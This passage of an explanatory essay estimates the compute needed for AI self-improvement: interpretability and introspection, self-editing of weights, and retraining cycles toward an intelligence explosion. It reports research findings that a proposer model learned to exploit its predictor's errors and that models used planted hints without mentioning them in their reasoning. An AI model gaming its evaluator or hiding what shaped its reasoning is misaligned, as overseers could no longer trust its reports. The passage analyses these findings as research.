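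Existing catalogues, though large, are also incomplete. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the Gemma and Llama suites leave out activations at the markers for the start and end of a text, and that Qwen Scope, a 2026 suite for a Chinese model family, filters out unusually large activations. A self-improving system that relied on such a catalogue could miss a fault in the activations the catalogue excludes.

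### Labelling the features

With millions of features, a model has to work out what each one represents. The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) describes the procedure. A model reads some passages on which a feature is active and some on which it is not, and explains the difference. A model then receives the explanation and a shuffled list of passages, and predicts which ones activate the feature. The explanation is scored by how accurate these predictions are.

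If the two requests use 5,000 tokens together, labelling one feature with the illustrative model takes 10^16 FLOP. Labelling a million features in each of 130 layers would take 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1% of the training run. With a billion features per layer, labelling would take as much compute as eleven training runs, which is more than training the autoencoders would take. A smaller model that used 32 billion weights per token, as Kimi K2 does, would need about a thirtieth of the compute. Checking the labels more closely would add to the compute. For each of four features, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 activations, which at 100 tokens each would be 100,000 tokens per feature.

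A label that scores well predicts when a feature is active, but it may be wrong about what the network does with the feature. McDougall and colleagues say researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality. To repair itself, a system would have to test its labels by changing features and observing the effects, as Templeton and colleagues did with the forgotten word.

### Tracing a circuit

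Researchers look for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular pieces of a calculation, because a list of features doesn't explain how the network gets from a question to an answer. One method uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but are trained to predict the output of a block of the network from its input. Researchers can then use the transcoder's features in place of the block's own calculation.

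To trace a circuit, the investigator runs the model on a single prompt and holds its attention patterns (how much each token draws on the others) fixed. The direct connections between features are then linear, so the investigator can calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one and draw a graph with features as nodes and contributions as links. The investigator then removes the parts of the graph that have little influence on the output token being studied. The remaining graph is a proposed explanation of how the network produced that token.

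With 50 active features per token in each layer, a 100-token prompt would produce a graph of 650,000 features in the illustrative model. Tracing what feeds into each feature takes at most about one backward pass over the prompt, so the whole graph would take up to 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or about a millionth of the training compute. A system could trace a few thousand of its mistakes with less than 1% of the training compute, but tracing a million prompts would take about as much compute as training a successor.

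The transcoders themselves take more compute. A concept often reappears in layer after layer, so newer "cross-layer" transcoders let one feature contribute to the output of every later layer. This produces simpler graphs but requires a set of weights for every pair of layers, or about 8,500 sets for 130 layers. McDougall and colleagues found that the compute would normally grow with the square of the number of layers. They made it grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers by skipping inactive features, although the number of weights still grows with the square. They trained full cross-layer transcoders only for their two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion weights.

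### How hard circuits are to find

An investigator might want a stronger result than an approximate graph, such as the smallest circuit, or set of components, that produces the same output without the rest of the network. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines how hard such problems are to solve for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of each layer of a language model. The problems include finding a small circuit that is sufficient for an output, and finding a small set of components whose removal or replacement changes the output. A circuit may have to work for one given input or for all inputs.

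Many of these requests are NP-hard. For every known method of solving an NP-hard problem, the running time in the worst case grows explosively as the problem gets bigger, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this. Finding circuits that must work for all inputs can be harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may be intractable. The usual ways around such results often fail too. Many of the requests stay hard when some features of the network or the circuit are small. Many also stay hard if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size, or if the method only has to be probably right.

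There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose 10 components out of 1,000. If testing each choice means running the illustrative model on a 100-token prompt, testing them all would take as much compute as training the model about 400 billion times.

These are worst-case results. Unless a central conjecture of computer science is false, no method can be both fast and correct for every possible network. However, trained networks may not be among the hard cases, and a method without guarantees might still usually find a good circuit. Training may favour networks with an orderly structure, though nobody has proved this.

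Adolfi and colleagues also identify requests that remain feasible. One is to find neurons that respond to every input on one list and to none on another, which only requires running the network on both lists. Another is to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one component it needs. The investigator lists the components in any order and imagines removing them one by one. The full network works and the empty one does not, so some removal must break it. Repeatedly halving the range locates such a removal in about ten tests for 1,000 components. The circuit may still contain many unnecessary components. Checking that none of them can be removed on its own takes at least one test per component. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops circuit searches with provable guarantees and compares how many evaluations these two kinds of circuit need.

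A repair needs only a partial model, so these modest requests may be enough for self-improvement. If the system changes the wrong part, a test may reveal the mistake. The hardness results matter more for a system that needs a guaranteed explanation of everything it does.

### Does a model have cheaper access to itself?

All of these methods take as much compute when a system uses them on itself as when an outside engineer does. But a model calculates its own activations whenever it runs, so it might be able to report on them without using these methods.

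In 2025, Song and colleagues proposed that a model introspects only if it can learn about its internal states more reliably than a third party could using the same amount of compute or less. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) contrasts this requirement of privileged access with a weaker definition, which requires only that the internal state causes the report. The two definitions differ on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. A model may infer from its erratic writing that its temperature is high, which meets the weaker definition but not the stronger one, because another model could infer the same thing from the same text.

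*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves as mixed. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models did after training on records of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

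Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task and Song and colleagues did not, which may explain some of the disagreement. The two groups also asked about different things. A model that predicts its own answer may do so by carrying out part of the calculation that would have produced it. That could count as privileged access, but it saves little compute compared with asking a copy of the model. Training may reduce the compute needed to acquire self-knowledge, though. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* cites work by Li and colleagues in which a model needed much less data to learn to explain itself than to explain another model.

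Later results leave the question unsettled. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) tests models on tasks designed to separate self-knowledge from inferences an outsider could make. It finds that leading models have privileged access to how they will behave, even without special training, but that this ability does not transfer easily between models or tasks.

A self-improving system would benefit most from knowing why it made a mistake, and running a copy that repeats the mistake does not show the cause. Models' own explanations of their mistakes are often wrong. In one experiment that the survey describes, the first option was always correct in a series of multiple-choice examples, and models picked up the habit of choosing it. In another, researchers planted hints in the prompt, and the models used them but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

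*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested models' self-reports by changing their internal states directly. In one example, Lindsey obtained a pattern for "all caps" by recording a model's activations on text in capitals and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. He then told the model that thoughts might be injected, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an unexpected pattern related to loudness or shouting. It did so before the injection had affected its output, so it could not have inferred this from its own words.

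At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. Other models did worse. To count a report as introspection, Lindsey requires it to be accurate and to depend causally, by an internal route, on the state it describes. He also requires the model to represent the fact that it is in that state, but he has only indirect evidence for this. The models may have invented other details in their reports, such as describing the thought as "overly intense". Injected patterns are also artificial, so the success rate could differ for a model's ordinary mistakes.

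*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies one set of components that influences whether a model reports an injection and another that influences where in the text the model locates it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites conflicting work, including a paper by Lederman and Mahowald that calls emergent introspection "content-agnostic". If that is right, a model may detect a disturbance without being able to identify it, which would make its reports much less useful for diagnosis.

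In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) offer an account of what a model can and cannot report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream affects, on average over 1,000 prompts, the chance of each token appearing now or later. Applied to an activation, it ranks the words the model is disposed to produce. In one test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, some layers later, "seven", though neither word appeared in the output.

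The lens captures a part of the activations called the J-space, which never accounts for more than 10% of their variance. To test whether this part matters for self-reports, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then replaced the pattern for its choice with the pattern for another item. When they swapped only the J-space part, the new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped only the rest, which held about 93% of the variance, the new item appeared there in 5% of trials. Experiments with injected thoughts gave similar results. Much of what the network computes therefore seems to be unavailable to its self-reports. For example, the model could continue a passage in the right tense without the word "past" appearing in the J-space. The word appeared there only when the researchers asked when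 the events took place.

The lens takes much less compute to build than a catalogue of features. If the 1,000 prompts had 1,000 tokens each, building it for the illustrative model would take about 25,000 backward passes over each prompt, or 5 × 10^22 FLOP in total. This is about a twelfth of the compute for a million-feature autoencoder in every layer. But the lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and an outsider with the weights can build it as easily as the system can.

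Asking the model takes even less compute. A self-report of 100 tokens uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP, so the compute for those autoencoders would be enough for about three billion reports. Self-reports are currently so unreliable that each is at best a hint about where to look, and the system would have to check it by other means. Repeating the question may not help, since the model could make the same mistake each time. Self-reports would not help the model find faults outside the J-space, so it would need the same tools as anyone else.

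## Changing weights, code and architecture

A system that has found a weakness in itself can respond in several ways, which differ in compute by a factor of up to tens of billions. The table ranks them by compute for the illustrative model, which has N = 1 trillion weights. T is the number of tokens the change involves. The figures cover making a change once, not finding or testing it.

| Change | Compute | Tokens in the example | FLOP | Share of training run |
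|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a prompt or a memory note | 2N × T | 1,000 | 2 × 10^15 | 1 in 60 billion |
| Rewrite part of the scaffold | 2N × T | 10,000 | 2 × 10^16 | 1 in 6 billion |
| Edit one located fact | 4N × T | 8,000 | 3 × 10^16 | 1 in 4 billion |
| Train a low-rank update | 4N × T | 1 billion | 4 × 10^21 | 0.003% |
| Fine-tune all the weights | 6N × T | 1 billion | 6 × 10^21 | 0.005% |
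| Train a new architecture from scratch | 6N × T | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 100% |

If T stays the same, the compute in every row except the last grows in proportion to N. Training compute grows faster, so those shares fall as models get larger.

### Prompts, memory and code

A model's behaviour depends on the text in its context window as well as its weights, so a new instruction or a note about a past mistake can change what it does. In *Learning to Self-Evolve*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights to rewrite its own instructions, rewarding each rewrite by how much it improved later answers. On database queries and general questions, it outperformed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rewrote instructions without this training. *Meta-TTL* (2026) optimises the instructions an agent follows when it learns from earlier attempts. This took 12 to 15 rounds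 and cost about $30–70 in fees per benchmark. One resulting rule is that an agent that repeats a mistake should find out why it ignored the earlier advice instead of restating that advice.

Writing a prompt takes little compute, but the model has to process the prompt every time it is used. For the illustrative model, a 10,000-token prompt takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP per use, so after 300,000 uses it has taken as much compute as fine-tuning on a billion tokens. Saving the processed prompt avoids most of this compute. Notes also take up space in the context window, and a wrong note misleads the model until someone removes it. Some systems therefore learn which notes to retrieve. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes a method in which the agent raises or lowers the value of each stored memory according to how well the task went.

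Rewriting the scaffold takes little more compute. A bad patch can crash the agent or disable a tool, but restoring the old file undoes the damage completely. Agents that rewrite their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, leave the model inside them unchanged. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this may limit progress in the long run, because the model that proposes the improvements does not get better at proposing them.

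### Editing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changed single facts by altering one matrix of weights. They first had to find where the model stores a fact. They ran it on the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of" and saved its activations. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle", so that it no longer gave the right answer, and restored the saved activations one at a time to see which brought back "Seattle". Across 1,000 facts, the activations that mattered most included those in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. There the important component was the feed-forward block, a part of each layer that processes every token separately.

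The second matrix in such a block works roughly like a lookup table. It takes in a key, a list of numbers that identifies the subject, and outputs a value, another list that represents the information the model stores about that subject. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes the Space Needle's stored location to Paris in three steps.

1. It runs the model on some short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the keys. This gives k.
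2. It searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when v replaces the matrix's output. It also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The search uses gradients, as training does, but adjusts only v and takes at most 20 steps.
3. It changes the matrix W so that k now produces v, with as little effect as possible on other keys:

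new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.

Here C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and Λ is a column of numbers proportional to v − Wk, the gap between the desired output and the current one. The change is called "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row.

The search runs for 20 steps on 20 texts of about 20 tokens each, so it processes about 8,000 tokens. It needs no gradients for the weights, so each token takes 4N FLOP, and the total for the illustrative model is 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The tracing takes about the same amount of compute, because tracing a ten-token prompt through 130 layers requires 1,300 short runs. Meng and colleagues needed about two seconds on one graphics processor to edit a model with 1.5 billion weights.

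Some of their edits carried over to related facts. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that Loch Lomond was nearby. Other edits changed more than intended. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model once described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office.

### Why many edits damage a model

A million located edits would take 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.03% of the illustrative training run, but the model may stop working long before the millionth edit.

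The keys for different subjects overlap, so changing the output for one also slightly changes the output for others. If an edit shifts the output for an unrelated subject by a tenth of the edit's size, the shift is too small to notice. But a thousand such shifts in random directions add up to about three times the size of a single edit. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that almost every ROME edit succeeded until somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th. Up to that point the model slowly lost earlier edits and general ability, and then a single "disabling edit" ruined it. Such edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

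Making all the edits at once works much better. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which calculates the changes jointly and spreads them over several layers. After 10,000 edits to a model with 6 billion weights, the model recalled 96.7% of the new facts, compared with 21.0% when ROME inserted them one by one. A self-improving system can't use this method directly, because it discovers its faults over time.

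Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, worked out how far the edited weights can drift. The upper limit on the weights' size rises in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, but only with the logarithm of that number if each edit protects them. They also derived an update that keeps the limit constant and gives the same result as making all the edits jointly. It needs a copy of the original weights and a running summary of the keys, which does not grow with the number of edits. For the illustrative model, the summary would take about 20 gigabytes per edited layer and the copy another 2 terabytes.

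After 10,000 edits with this method, a model with 8 billion weights still produced 91.3% of the new answers. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 70.5%, only two points lower than after the first 1,000 edits. But its score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged was just 8.8%.

Other researchers have found different ways to keep a model stable through repeated edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) traces the collapse to distortion of the dominant directions in the weight matrices, on which general ability depends, and filters out the parts of an edit that disturb them. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, show that long-lasting editing methods rescale each update using running averages, and that they collapse immediately without this step. Accumulated damage therefore seems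 to be more a fault of particular methods than an unavoidable result of editing. Still, nearly all this work concerns facts, such as who holds an office. To reason better, a system would need to change its skills, which may not be stored in a single matrix.

### Training on new text

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix as it is, trains two thin matrices and adds their product to it. In the illustrative model, a matrix of 25,000 by 25,000 has 625 million weights, while two thin matrices of width 16 have 800,000 together. LoRA saves only about a third of the compute of full fine-tuning, because the training program still runs the whole network forwards and backwards. It saves a much larger share of the memory, because the program stores several extra numbers for each weight it adjusts and LoRA adjusts far fewer.

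Both methods can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones, and the loss can be hard to detect. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 successive factual edits with several methods. In three of five combinations of model and method, the model fell to chance on MMLU, although the edits still scored 100%. A gently tuned LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged, but the model became worse at judging which documents were reliable, even about facts that Anand had not edited. Its accuracy fell from 59% to 47% when it received a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one. A system that tested only the targeted ability would have accepted all these changes.

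### A model that writes its own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write the text for its own fine-tuning. Their method, SEAL, teaches the model the contents of a passage as follows.

1. The model reads the passage and writes a "self-edit", a list of statements that follow from it.
2. A training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit and the passage, using LoRA.
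3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers keep the best of five self-edits for each passage and train the model to write more like them.

A model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. Adding statements the model wrote itself to the fine-tuning data raised the score to 39.7%. After two rounds of SEAL it reached 47.0%, slightly higher than with statements written by the much larger GPT-4.1. When the model learned 200 passages together, the rounds of SEAL added less, raising the score from 41.0% to 43.8%.

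In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose the data transformations and training settings for learning visual puzzles. SEAL raised its success rate from 20% to 72.5%. This test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because fine-tuning could solve them. The model solved all eight when it used settings designed by people.

Each trial update took 30–45 seconds. One round had 750 trials (50 passages, five self-edits each, three repeats) and took about six hours on two graphics processors. The training arithmetic can have taken little of that time. If a copy trains ten times on 500 tokens, it needs 4N × 5,000 FLOP, or 1.4 × 10^14 for this model, which one processor can do in under a second. The rest of the time probably went on running many small steps in sequence and on generating and grading answers. In the illustrative model, 750 such updates would take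 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP, an eight-millionth of the training run's compute.

Whether a self-edit helps depends on the model's current weights, so the researchers had to run new trials after each round. When the SEAL model learned one passage after another, its scores on earlier passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse. Pari told VentureBeat that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own outputs, seems to cause less forgetting than fine-tuning on examples.

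In SEAL, people write the instruction that tells the model what kind of self-edit to produce. Cheong and colleagues let a newer model write this instruction and choose some of the training settings. The newer model's best result was 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best human-written instruction. Its ideas quickly became similar, and showing it a record of past attempts could make this happen faster.

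### Changing the architecture

If a system changes how its layers connect, the old weights may be of little use and the successor may need full retraining. Enlarging the existing network can take much less training. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose parts learn at different speeds. During "sleep", it activates new weights in a slower part and trains the larger network to reproduce what the smaller one had learned. It then "dreams" by generating practice material and training on it. The new weights give it room to learn while overwriting less of what it has already learned.

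Suppose the illustrative model grew by 10% and the larger network learned from the smaller one on 100 billion tokens. Running the smaller network takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token and training the larger one takes 6.6 × 10^12, so the whole process would take 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.7% of the original training run. The larger network could also learn the smaller one's mistakes.

### Weights that change while the network runs

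In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks that keep changing their own weights as they run. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, presents a practical version. For each input, the matrix produces its ordinary output, a key, a query and a learning rate. The layer multiplies the matrix by the key to get the value currently stored under that key, and by the query to get a new value. It then moves the stored value towards the new one by an amount that depends on the learning rate. Since the same matrix produces the keys, queries and learning rates, each change also affects how the layer makes later changes.

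Each step takes three multiplications by the matrix and one update of all its entries. That is about eight operations per entry, compared with two for a fixed matrix. The matrix also has about three times as many rows, because of the extra outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would therefore need about 24 million operations per step instead of 2 million. This increase is a constant factor of about 12, so it doesn't grow with the length of the run. For a large model, memory could be the bigger problem, because each conversation would need its own version of every matrix that changes.

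Irie and colleagues compared their network with a similar one in which a fixed matrix controls the changes. The two did about equally well at learning image categories from a few examples. When the task changed from handwritten characters to photographs partway through, the self-modifying network got 53.3% of the photographs right, against 50.4% for the other network. The self-modifying network can adapt how it learns, but it still needs ordinary training to set good starting values, which encode what *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) calls the "seed self-modification algorithm".

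### Does a system need to edit its own weights?

Compute is a strong argument against editing weights directly. For one token, a backward pass takes 4N FLOP and shows how a small change in each of the N weights would affect the error. Changing the weights one at a time and rerunning the network after each change would take 2N² FLOP, which is 2 × 10^24 for the illustrative model. To improve on training, a system that worked out a good edit by reasoning would have to get similar information with less compute than a backward pass, and would still have to run the edited network to check the edit. Even ROME, which edits weights directly, uses gradients to choose the value it inserts.

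But gradients only give the effects of very small changes, and a system that understood a mechanism might find a large, useful change directly. In two papers from November 2026, models edit their own weights without a gradient step. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a model writes a program that constructs a change to its weights. If the edited model solves more held-out problems, it replaces the old one and writes the next edit. SEAL, by contrast, discards the updated copy after each trial. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent makes a rank-one change to one attention layer, using a direction it found in its own activations, and then wastes fewer steps on its tasks. Of four model sizes, only the one with 27 billion weights found an edit that held up.

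These results show that weights can be usefully changed without training, but not that editing can generally replace training. A rank-one change to a 25,000 by 25,000 matrix contains only 50,000 independent numbers, so it is probably better suited to strengthening or suppressing something the model can already do than to adding a body of knowledge. The compute needed depends on how many candidate edits fail. If the illustrative model tested each candidate on a million tokens, testing 3,000 of them would take as much compute as fine-tuning on a billion tokens.

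Many people who expect rapid self-improvement think that it doesn't depend on editing weights. They compare the weights to a compiled program, which few programmers would try to improve by hand when they have the source code. For a neural network, the source code is the training program, the data and the architecture, all of which a model can read. Claude's improvements to training code are edits to this source code. An agent can also build better tools or find better research methods without knowing anything about its own activations. It seems to me that self-improvement doesn't require self-inspection, and current practice supports this. Self-inspection is optional, and worth the compute only where it prevents enough failed attempts.

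Predicting whether a change to the training program will help is also hard. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose such changes. Scoring 25,600 proposals with real training runs would have taken about 1.15 million hours of graphics-processor time and cost over $16 million, even on a network of 486 million weights. To avoid most of these runs, they used a language model to predict the gains from records of real experiments. With a fixed set of records, the predictor's rankings eventually became worse than random, because the proposer learned to exploit its errors. The researchers corrected this by regularly running some of the highest-rated proposals and adding the results to the records. The resulting proposer, with 27 billion weights, beat the much stronger general model GPT-6-sol on tasks it had not seen.

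## Retraining a successor and the length of each cycle

When a model writes a better training program, the gain appears only once the program has trained a successor, which takes months for a leading model. Retraining therefore takes time as well as compute, so a laboratory that needs a year for each successor gets one improved AI researcher a year, however good its ideas are.

### Why a new design usually needs a new run

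A network whose layers connect in a new way usually needs full retraining, because training fits each weight to its place in one particular network. After the change, a weight that used to help identify place names multiplies an unrelated quantity.

A new training method leaves the old weights usable, but it improves only later training. Suppose the illustrative model has finished its 20 trillion tokens when someone finds a method that learns twice as much from each token. Training on another 2 trillion tokens with the new method adds the equivalent of 4 trillion, a gain of 20%. Retraining from scratch on 20 trillion tokens with the new method gives the equivalent of 40 trillion, a gain of 100%.

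A laboratory can shorten the new run only so far, because training adjusts the weights in steps and each step starts from the weights that the last one produced. At 4 million tokens per step, the illustrative run has 5 million steps, which take about 100 days at 1.7 seconds each. More chips can make each step quicker, but a step still has to go through some 130 layers in order, forwards and then backwards, and the chips have to exchange their results. More chips can also process more text per step, so that the run needs fewer steps, but beyond a certain point the extra text mostly repeats information already in the rest of the step. Even at a tenth of a second per step, 5 million steps would take almost six days.

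### How long training runs last

The research group Epoch AI keeps a table of training times that extends to July 2025. GPT-3 took 15 days to train in 2020. The six models in the table that used more than 10^25 FLOP, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 3 in February 2025, each took 89 to 104 days. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 but took five fewer days, so laboratories have mostly used their extra chips for larger runs rather than shorter ones.

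Developers could have chosen to train models faster. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre can do 23 such runs each month. At that rate, the whole site could train the illustrative model in about a week. But chips used for one large run are unavailable for anything else. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total.

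There is also a best length for a run, which Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* derives from the cost of starting too early. Suppose a laboratory wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and a run has to keep the chips and methods it started with. If these improve at a combined rate g, a run that starts L years before the deadline achieves a result proportional to

L × e^(−gL).

Starting a training run later means better chips and methods but less time to use them. The product of training time and efficiency is largest when the run's length, L, is 1/g, where g is the combined growth rate of chips and methods. With methods becoming 3 times as efficient each year and chips 1.35 times as cost-effective, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, which makes the best length 8.6 months. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4 times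 a year since 2020 and would reach this limit around 2027, with a possible range of 2025 to 2029.

The formula also implies that faster progress favours shorter runs. If methods doubled in efficiency every month, g would be about 8.6 and the best run would last six weeks. A laboratory whose research was accelerating would therefore have a reason to shorten its runs even if it did not care how long its cycles were.

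A cycle is longer than its training run because research comes before the run and testing comes after. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement.

### Five doublings become six

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, without more hardware. Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as a rough research note, examines whether retraining would prevent this. He starts from when AI does all AI research and measures progress in doublings of software efficiency, each of which halves the compute needed for the same result.

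Davidson first leaves retraining out. Better software makes the AI researchers more productive, but further improvements also become harder to find. Using estimates of how quickly this happens, he concludes that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. The estimate is very uncertain, and the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

He then splits the cycle into two steps, improving the software and retraining the AI. To double the overall pace, the laboratory has to halve the time for each step. Five software doublings halve the time for the first step, but they don't shorten the training run, because the laboratory normally uses them to train more capable models. To halve the retraining time, it has to use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute in half the time. The pace of the whole cycle therefore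 doubles after six software doublings instead of five.

The same reasoning turns any number N into N + 1. To see what this does to the acceleration, suppose the first doubling takes one month. If the pace doubles every five doublings, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, and the total for an endless series of them is

1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + … = 7.7 months.

If the pace doubles every six doublings, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, and the total time is 9.2 months. Progress still accelerates, but the process takes about a fifth longer, which matches Davidson's estimate.

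Retraining makes more difference when acceleration would otherwise be very fast. If a single doubling were enough to double the pace, the total time would be 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 months. With retraining, doubling the pace would take two doublings, and the total would be 3.4 months, 70% longer.

### A larger delay in the toy model

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, in which retraining causes a much longer delay. The model begins just after a laboratory has trained an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do AI research as well as people can. That training took 10^29 FLOP over 100 days. From then on, half of the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to further training. In the comparison case without retraining, all the compute goes to research and every improvement takes effect at once. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes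 infinite in the model. Davidson expects efficiency to reach some real limit before then.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, 100-day first run | Months with retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

With three doublings, retraining lengthens the time from 5 months to 16, slightly more than tripling it. If the first training run takes 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the time. Davidson concludes that an explosion in under 10 months is unlikely unless training runs have become shorter before it starts, or AI improves a lot in ways that need no retraining.

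The delay is long because new training has to add noticeably to the 100 days of training the model already has. Davidson measures training in effective training compute, which counts each FLOP for more when the training method is more efficient. Total effective training compute is only 1.6 times its starting value after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 days and 13 times after 200.

The two analyses reach different results because they start the explosion with training runs of different lengths. In the spreadsheet, software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025 when the explosion begins, but training still takes 100 days. In the first analysis, the laboratory shortens its runs as progress speeds up, so a 100-day run would have shrunk to about 10 days by the time progress was ten times as fast. The spreadsheet's assumption fits a sudden jump to full automation, while the first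 analysis fits a gradual transition.

Recent evidence favours a gradual transition. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, while people were still involved in building them. This makes the smaller delay more plausible, if laboratories shorten their runs as they speed up.

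### Ways around the wait

The six-doubling argument assumes that no research happens during a training run. In practice, a laboratory can do both at once. If research takes nine months and training takes three, a laboratory that overlaps them could produce a successor every nine months instead of every twelve. But a method discovered the day after a run begins may have to wait for the next run. Overlap lets a laboratory start cycles more often, but it doesn't reduce the time it takes to turn a discovery into a better AI researcher.

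Davidson also assumes that halving the compute halves the training time, and warns that retraining could slow progress much more if laboratories cannot spread training over enough chips. Whether the time halves depends on how the compute is reduced. If a new method needs half as much text, the run has half as many steps, but if it needs a smaller network and the same text, the number of steps stays the same and the time falls only if each step gets quicker.

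Efficiency gains can be large enough to matter. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro with about one-fiftieth of the training compute, a gain of between five and six doublings. If a laboratory used all of those doublings to shorten training, a 100-day run would take two days on the same chips. Magic instead went on to train a better model with ten times as much compute. Laboratories that compete on capability may be reluctant to use many of their doublings for shorter runs.

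Retraining would be the greatest obstacle if improvement required a new base model. Laboratories produce a base model through pretraining, the main training run on text, then improve it through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for how well its base models predict text they have not seen. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

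OpenAI made these measurements on a small amount of text, and a change in how its models split text into tokens may have distorted them. But GPT-5.2 was far more useful than GPT-4, so a self-improving system could probably make a lot of progress between pretraining runs. The table's column without retraining shows the extreme case, where every gain takes effect immediately, as a better prompt or a more efficient way of running the model might. The real delay should fall between that column and the others.

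But post-training has its own waiting times. In reinforcement learning, a model has to finish a task before the training program can grade it, so longer tasks should slow training. In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke discusses why this has not slowed progress more. Post-training also did not make pretraining obsolete. OpenAI's base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had improved greatly by GPT-6.2.

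### Can a cycle shrink to nothing?

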